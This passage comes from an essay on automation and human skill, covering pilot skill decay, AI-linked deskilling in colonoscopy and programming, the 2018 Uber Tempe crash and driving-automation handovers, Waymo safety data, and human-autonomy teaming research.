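An older experiment supports that claim by measuring forgetting directly. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without practice. Their control of the aircraft had hardly suffered, but they had forgotten much of the procedure. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles on skill decay across many kinds of work and also found that physical tasks suffered less than cognitive ones.

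One reason is that pilots get far more practice at hand flying than at any particular procedure. Each hour of hand flying involves thousands of small corrections, which pilots soon make without thinking. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared such skills to "tying shoes or riding a bike."

Feedback probably matters too. When the nose drops, the instruments show it at once, which prompts the pilot to correct it. But nothing in the cockpit reminds a pilot who has forgotten to look at the chart. A skipped step may have no visible effect for several minutes, and by then the pilot has to work out what went wrong as well as fix it.

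Researchers do find that manual flying skills fade, though, when they measure them finely enough. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots hand-fly a simulated landing approach along the radio beams that lead to the runway. The long-haul pilots, who made only two or three real landings a month, were less precise than the short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted precision much better than total experience or the time since flight school. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had reported a similar relationship in 2010. In Ebbatson's doctoral research, an examiner rated many pilots of highly automated aircraft as poor at a demanding manual task, and pilots with more recent hand-flying practice did better.

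These results are compatible with Casner's. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed the beams, whereas Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot can become less precise without making such an error. However, pilots were not randomly assigned to short-haul or long-haul work, and the two groups flew different Airbus models. The models have similar controls, but the aircraft may still explain some of the difference between the groups.

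Pilots therefore need occasional practice at hand flying and more frequent practice at procedures and diagnosis, however well they first learned them. American licensing rules reflect this. A private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in good weather, but must not fly on instruments after six months without instrument practice.

### What regulators require and what they advise

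Airline pilots fly all the time, so rules about long breaks do not help them. Regulators have instead tried to make airlines provide more practice, mostly through advice:

| Year | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety alert encouraged airlines to promote hand flying when conditions are suitable | Advice |
| 2013 | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a similar bulletin | Advice |
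| 2013 | An FAA rule made airlines train pilots in stalls, upsets and certain kinds of hand flying, by March 2019 | Required |
| 2014 | The International Civil Aviation Organization added upset training to its standards for airlines | International standard, which countries put into their own law |
| 2016 | European rules made airlines include upset training in their regular courses | Required |
| 2017 | The FAA replaced its 2013 alert with one that gave more attention to training | Advice |
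| 2019 | European rules required new airline pilots to take an upset course that includes at least three hours in a real aircraft | Required |
| 2022 | The FAA published detailed guidance on flightpath management, which covers hand flying, the use of automation and monitoring | Advice |

An upset is an unintended extreme attitude or speed, such as a steep bank with the nose pointing down. The American rule followed a law that Congress passed in 2010, after a Colgan Air crew reacted wrongly to a stall warning near Buffalo and 50 people died. The rule also requires pilots to practice slow flight, flying with unreliable airspeed, and flying arrivals and departures by hand. They can do all of this in a simulator.

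Neither the FAA nor EASA sets a minimum amount of hand flying on passenger flights. In January 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA for lacking a good way to find out how often airline pilots flew by hand, and for not making sure that airline training covered manual flying adequately. The FAA agreed to develop further guidance, and the 2022 document is the fullest version of that guidance.

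Hand flying raises the crew's workload, so making it compulsory can add risk. A captain who turns the autopilot off in crowded airspace to meet a quota takes a risk now to maintain a skill that may never be needed. The FAA's advice therefore lets airlines decide when hand flying is appropriate, but an airline can comply by writing a policy that its pilots hardly use.

The advice also only partly fits the evidence. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but keeps the flight director and the moving map practices moving the controls, the skill that fades least with disuse. Casner and colleagues doubted that following the flight director by hand was enough even to maintain the habit of scanning the instruments. Navigation and diagnosis need different exercises, and Casner's group suggested that pilots could do some of these on an ordinary computer.

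Evidence that any of this works is limited. In experiments for the FAA, Rodney Rogers and colleagues found that pilots with classroom and simulator training recovered a real light aircraft from upsets better than untrained pilots did. This is good evidence that upset training transfers to a real aircraft soon afterwards, but it doesn't show that the training helps an airline crew three years later. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three failures than those who had not. An earlier study from the same group suggests a reason, since it found that airline pilots handled emergencies well in the form they had rehearsed, but less well when the same emergencies came as a surprise.

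The evidence that hand flying on ordinary flights preserves manual skills consists of correlations like Haslbeck and Hoermann's. A proper trial would assign some crews to fly by hand more often and compare their skills with other crews' a year later, but nobody seems to have done this. Accident records can't show whether the practice helps, because accidents are rare and aircraft improved over the same years.

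### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The same question applies to doctors who use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

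In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

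This observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that heavier workloads could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

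The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients, or for how long doctors spent looking, on which there were no data. The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

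In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial confined to that period would have appeared to show that AI raised detection, from 22.4% without it to 25.3%, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison had already come to depend on it. They may be right, but detection was lower than before even with AI, so the patients or the working conditions may have differed between the periods, and AI may have had little to do with the fall.

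Two other studies did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
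|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret, because they were still learning and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period.

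Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any effect might last only as long as the exposure. But Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre where half the rooms had AI and found no decline in detection in the other rooms over three years. That counts against this explanation, unless improvement for other reasons hid a loss. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI much, since it did not help them find more polyps.

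Together, these studies provide only weak evidence that AI has made doctors less skilled. They are a good reason to run the randomised crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

### Programmers who never learned

The Polish doctors were experts, so the worry was that they had lost a skill. A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skill, a problem that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes from deskilling. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied never-skilling with a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming.

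The study's 52 participants were programmers who used Python, a common programming language, but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short exercises with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

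The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%). If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, though four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

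Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked it one or two questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
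| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |

Asking for explanations may well protect learning, but these results don't establish that. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also very small.

The main result is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. But the study tested what people knew minutes after a short task, not whether they became worse programmers. Someone who needed Trio every day would see the same ideas again and have more chances to learn them. Participants were also told to finish as fast as they could, which discourages people from stopping to understand what they are doing.

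*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger experiment with a similar result. Among about a thousand high-school students, access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

People who have lost a skill need different training from people who never learned it. Experts who are out of practice usually relearn faster than they first learned, and they remember what good work looks like, so a refresher may be enough. People who never learned may not realise that anything is missing, and they need to do some of the work without help first. The 747 pilots had all learned to fly on basic instruments before they had much automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on that early training.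 Bainbridge had much the same concern about the next generation of operators.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and airliners no longer carry navigators who find their position from the stars. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that something similar may be happening in colonoscopy. If AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding how to handle what they find. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading.

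The principle is sound, but the Polish study gives little sign that doctors used their attention better elsewhere. Detection with AI was no higher than before, and nobody measured how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel wall. A hospital that wants to claim its doctors have redirected their attention should be able to say which part of their work has improved.

Their condition can be turned into a test of which skills people should keep. A skill passes if people will need it when the machine is absent or wrong and they have no other option that is safe and quick enough, such as stopping the work, using a second machine or calling on a colleague who still has the skill. It also passes if they need it to check the machine's ordinary output or to learn another skill that passes.

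Pilots may not need to know how to tune radio beacons for much longer, as satellite navigation is replacing the beacons. They still need to know where the aircraft is and notice when an instrument is wrong, because they cannot stop in mid-air to look for help. Judgments about which skills are worth keeping sometimes change. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites.

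How much people should practise a skill depends on how often they will need it. Suppose a hospital does 2,000 colonoscopies a year, and relying on AI really does lower unaided adenoma detection by six percentage points. If the AI is out of order for 1% of examinations, doctors will miss adenomas in about one extra patient a year (20 × 0.06 = 1.2), and the hospital could avoid this by postponing those appointments. If half the rooms have no AI, doctors will miss adenomas in about 60 extra patients. Even where the equipment never breaks down, doctors have a reason to keep the skill, because they must catch what the AI overlooks. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

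Programmers don't need to remember the exact syntax of a library, since they can look it up in seconds, and Shen and Tamkin left syntax out of their quiz for a similar reason. Finding errors remains a necessary skill as long as a person has to approve the code. If other programs become reliable enough to catch the errors, fewer people will need that skill, but somebody will still have to judge whether those programs are reliable.

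## The Tempe crash and the handover of control in automated cars

An airline crew at cruising altitude usually has minutes to recover when automation fails, but a driver may have only a few seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo fitted with sensors and software that Uber was developing to drive without human help. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to take over if the software failed, was streaming a television show on her phone.

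The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the software's records and cameras that filmed the road and the operator.

### The last six seconds

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car needed about two seconds of hard braking to stop. But the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object as she walked steadily across the road.

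| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement and response | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane | Looking down |
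| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software held back from braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Turned the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the second had passed, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond.

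The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber's radar and the Volvo's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the system also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed the car greatly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber fixed both problems and left Volvo's system on.

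### What Uber asked of one operator

Uber's operators had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. They also had to recognise emergencies themselves. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the same 11-mile route 73 times with the software driving. Nineteen minutes before the crash, when the software sounded an alert and disengaged, she took over in three seconds. As the car approached Herzberg, she had to notice the danger without an alert.

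She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and on an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, with the second in the passenger seat recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two people. We can't know whether a colleague busy with a laptop would have seen Herzberg, but having one in the next seat would probably have deterred the driver from streaming a television show.

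The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because she set up her phone before the drive and streamed a show throughout it. Months of watching software that usually drove without trouble may have convinced her that little would happen if she looked away, though this is hard to distinguish from ordinary rule-breaking.

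Uber's records suggest the problem went beyond one employee. Its managers rarely checked the videos of operators, and usually only after someone reported a problem, yet they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

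### Who has to watch the road

Carmakers and regulators use a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. For safety, the most important differences are who has to watch the road and who has to act when the system reaches its limits:

| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2: assistance, up to steering and speed control together | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
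| 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions | The car | The driver, when asked |
| 4: the car drives itself in certain places or conditions | The car | The car |
| 5: the car drives itself everywhere | The car | The car |

Uber was trying to build a level 4 car, but during testing the operator had the duties of a level 2 driver. We therefore can't infer much about a test operator's job from the car's intended level.

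Level 2 systems, which control steering and speed while the driver supervises, are common in ordinary cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in workload between driving by hand and supervising a level 2 system. But people looked away from the road more when the system was on, by about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

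An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), reported average workload ratings of 43.5% for manual driving and 22.7% for highly automated driving, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Drivers of highly automated cars also completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers did. However, the review relied on drivers' own ratings of workload and included systems that did not need constant supervision. The two reviews are compatible if most of the reduction in workload comes from no longer having to supervise the system. De Winter and colleagues also found that drivers using automation noticed more of their surroundings than manual drivers did if they were motivated or told to look for things, but less if they did something else.

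Evidence that level 2 drivers take up other activities, such as texting, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi found a large increase in three simulator samples but no statistically significant increase in seven samples from real roads. They also found signs that journals had published larger effects more readily. But many of the road studies had an experimenter in the car, which probably discouraged drivers from picking up their phones.

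### Hands first, understanding later

At level 3, a driver may read or watch a film until the car sends a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The driver then has to notice the signal, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, and brake or steer.

Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel as soon as they hear a tone, without knowing anything about the traffic. Understanding the traffic takes longer, because a single glance shows where other cars are but not how fast they are approaching. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed people traffic videos lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People placed the cars more accurately as viewing time increased, up to 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver doesn't always need to know this much, since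 braking for an obstacle straight ahead requires less knowledge of the traffic than changing lanes.

Even a driver who is watching the road may not realize that they need to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car ahead moved aside to reveal an obstacle that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Many had expected their own car to deal with it.

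Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies to find out how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or a dangerous event. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same experiments show what makes the difference:

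| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time before the driver must act | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having had the eyes closed* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
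| A sound instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Handheld devices delay takeover much more than other visual tasks do, probably because drivers have to put the device down and move their arms. Drivers also take over more slowly when they get a longer warning, but this is not necessarily bad, because they use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position. A very fast takeover can be a sign of danger, and some experiments found that hurried drivers braked or steered too sharply.

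The average probably understates how long an unprepared driver would need, because most experiments tested the same people more than once. It also leaves out people who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may hurry less because they can't get hurt. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on rare, extremely slow responses, such as those of sleeping drivers, so designers cannot choose a safe warning time from an average.

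### Monitoring the driver

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, and a camera warned the driver and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Regulators have since applied a similar idea to ordinary cars. The European Union began requiring distraction warnings in newly approved models in July 2024 and in all new cars in July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down for about three and a half seconds. A separate UN regulation requires level 2 systems to check that drivers are paying attention. The United States had no equivalent federal requirement when the European one began.

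Such a warning would probably have interrupted some of the Tempe operator's longer glances. But drivers adapt to monitoring. In 2024 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but also spent more time on other activities just after a warning, when the next was not yet due. Monitoring also can't detect a lack of understanding. The 21 people who hit the obstacle on the test track would have passed a check on where they were looking.

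### Lengthening the warning

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for level 3 systems on motorways, and since 2023 it has covered speeds of up to 130 km/h. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" after at least ten seconds, slowing gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car also has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted in and awake.

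At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to start braking or steering will travel 98 metres first. One who needs 7 to 12 seconds to grasp the layout of the traffic will travel between 250 and 430 metres in that time. Ten seconds is more than enough to regain control, but too short for some drivers to understand a busy road.

Zhang's meta-analysis found that longer warnings slow takeovers. It measured only takeover time, although Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, also credits it with finding that longer warnings improve takeovers. The evidence on quality comes from smaller reviews. One review of eleven studies found that longer warnings were associated with better takeovers, and that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

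An automated car can warn its driver well before a motorway exit, because the exit is on the map, but not before an obstacle that its sensors have only just detected. The longest-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, a distance the car would cover in about five seconds at 130 km/h. The UN rules therefore require the car itself to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent, whereas Uber relied mainly on its operator to do so.

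This makes level 3 a more reasonable division of work than the one in Tempe, but it is expensive to build and few people can buy it. Mercedes-Benz won the first approval under the UN rules in 2021, then left the feature out of the revised S-Class it launched in early 2026, reportedly because of low demand and high costs.

### Removing the driver

Level 4 taxis avoid the handover by having nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, carries paying passengers this way in several cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury (confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Later company figures covering more than twice that distance showed similar reductions.

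Waymo did these analyses itself, and comparisons with human drivers depend on how many minor crashes people fail to report. But serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, and the difference is large. The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied.

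Good results for one company do not show that driverless cars are safe in general. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but a human driver would probably not have moved the car. Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following year.

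Driverless cars also still need people elsewhere. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that some waited too long for an answer and blocked traffic. One person can support many cars when their problems are unrelated, but a power cut gives them all the same problem simultaneously.

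## Machines as team members: the synthetic teammate experiments

When a Waymo car sends a question to remote staff, they advise it but do not drive it. This is closer to teamwork than to a handover of control. Some human factors researchers have tried for decades to design machines for this kind of cooperation, and they now call their field human-autonomy teaming. It studies people and partly autonomous machines that depend on each other to do a shared task. Critics, most prominently the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, argue that a machine should be a tool, and that calling it a teammate misleads designers and users.

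### One system made of people and machines

The idea behind the field is older than its name. In the 1980s Erik Hollnagel and David Woods began to argue that people and their machines form a joint cognitive system, a single unit that should be judged by its combined performance. Edwin Hutchins gave a good example in his study of how airline crews keep track of their landing speeds. The crew looks up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight, then slides small markers to those speeds around the edge of the airspeed dial. The pilots can then compare the needle with the markers instead of remembering the numbers. Testing only the pilots' memory, or only the dial, would not show how well the crew and instruments together control the aircraft's speed.

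Researchers who take this view have to test people and machines together, because separate tests can't show how well they perform as a team. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### What makes a good team player

The joint-system view doesn't tell a designer how to make the parts work together. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) tried to fill this gap in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* by examining how people coordinate. The paper starts from the agreement, usually unspoken, that people make to work towards shared goals and to warn each other before dropping out. Drivers have such an agreement about the rules of the road. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital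 may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

Team members also have to be predictable so that others can plan around them. Klein and colleagues noticed that this conflicts with a popular goal in software design, making programs adapt to their users. For example, a menu that moves recently used commands to the top saves some searching, but its user can no longer learn where each command is.

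A team member is directable if others can change what it is doing as conditions change. If a drone operator learns that a helicopter has entered the area, the operator should be able to keep the drone out of that area without cancelling its mission or rewriting its software. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, consider this one of two fundamental requirements, the other being that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next.

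The third requirement is common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that team members share and know they share. In an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, someone entered a critical event on a large shared map. The brigade commander could see it but could not tell whether one of his staff, who had the same display, had noticed it, so he phoned to check.

Finally, a team member has to signal its state, including difficulties that have not yet become failures. The Boeing 747SP's autopilot gave no such signal while it compensated for the lost engine power. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such an alarm tends to sound too early in some situations and too late in others. An experimental Army helicopter system, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, dealt with an easier part of the problem. It displayed its estimate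 of what the crew was trying to do, and the pilots could correct it with a button press. Its designers found that this improved performance and made pilots more willing to accept the system.

These requirements are plausible, but Klein and colleagues derived them from human teamwork and did not compare machines that met them with machines that did not. They also doubted that any foreseeable machine could fully meet them. They thought future agents might join a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking instructions literally and missing nuances.

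### Shifting control during the work

The first practical attempts at cooperation were more modest. Engineers let the division of work change from minute to minute, rather than fixing it in advance as designers using the Fitts list did. The system decides when to take over more of the work or give some back in adaptive automation, while the person decides in adaptable automation.

An adaptive system needs some way to tell when a person needs help. In a 2007 study by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, people controlled several simulated drones while sensors recorded their brain activity and other physiological signals. A neural network trained on each person's signals estimated in real time whether their workload was high. If it was, the system made the task easier.

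Help triggered by the signals improved performance compared with no help, but making a task easier would help almost anyone. It also worked better than help that arrived at random times, and it worked better when the researchers set the level of difficulty that triggered it for each person instead of using a group average. These last two results are good evidence that the timing mattered. But a control room would have to fit its operators with sensors and calibrate the system for each of them.

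Operators may be able to judge when they need help. In a later drone simulation, people did slightly better at first when they switched the help on themselves than when physiological signals triggered it, but performance with the physiological trigger improved over later sessions.

The kind of help matters too. In one experiment, 60 students drove a simulated ground vehicle while looking for enemy fighters on video and monitoring a map for changes. Half got a sound whenever the map changed, and half got automatic driving. When the system provided this help only in demanding periods, workload fell with the sounds but rose with automatic driving. The students' visual load was too high, and driving was already the easy part of the job.

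Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, preferred to leave the decision with the person. They compared the arrangement to a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play with a word or two, and the players, who have practised it, work out the details. A drone operator might call a play for watching a road and let the software choose the aircraft, route and camera. The operator could also specify the aircraft or the route and delegate the rest. For this to work, the person and the software need a shared model of how each task breaks down into smaller ones.

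*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag. Each person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, controlling them by calling plays, steering them from point to point by hand, or both. The flexible interface improved performance. It let a person call a play for most of the robots and steer one by hand when the play did not suit the situation.

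An adaptive system saves the person from deciding how to divide the work, but it changes that division without being asked, which can cause mode confusion. An adaptable system is more predictable, but delegating adds work when the person is already busy. If calling a play takes 20 seconds of attention during an emergency, the result is the clumsy automation that Wiener found in cockpits. As a compromise, the system can offer help that the person accepts with one button press, though the offer still interrupts them.

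Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared changing allocations with fixed automation or manual control:

| Outcome | Average improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Handling failures and staying aware of the situation | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

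These figures are approximate. All three intervals are exactly the same width, which would be a strange coincidence since different sets of studies measured the three outcomes. The figures suggest moderate benefits but don't show whether adaptive or adaptable automation is better, because Johnson counted both as adaptive. The analysis also mixes comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual control, which is easier to outperform.

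Designers may find the differences between triggers more useful. Johnson found the largest gains when the system responded to the person's state, such as high workload, and smaller ones when it responded to an event. The smallest and least consistent gains came when it responded to poor performance. In experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, a system that stepped in after poor performance sometimes made people more anxious and tired than one they controlled or one that responded to events. People may experience such help as a reprimand. Very few studies tested whether changing the allocation preserves manual skill. Of the two that included a manual test afterwards, one found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

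### A computer model as pilot

In all these systems, a person still supervises a machine. Nancy Cooke and her colleagues instead gave a machine one of the three jobs in a team. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the machine, and *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the project.

The team flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft and a photographer operated the camera. For each target, the navigator had to tell the pilot about any limits on speed and altitude, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a speed and altitude that suited the camera, and the photographer had to tell the others when the picture was good. A mission lasted up to 40 minutes and had 11 or 12 targets.

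The team communicated by text chat because the synthetic pilot could handle text better than speech. The pilot was built on ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember, learn and pay attention. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could handle some misspelt messages, but the researchers still had to give its human teammates templates for what to write.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared thirty teams that flew five missions each. In ten teams, the pilot was the synthetic model. In another ten, the pilot was a person as new to the task as their two teammates. In the last ten, the pilot was a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

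| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Trained experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
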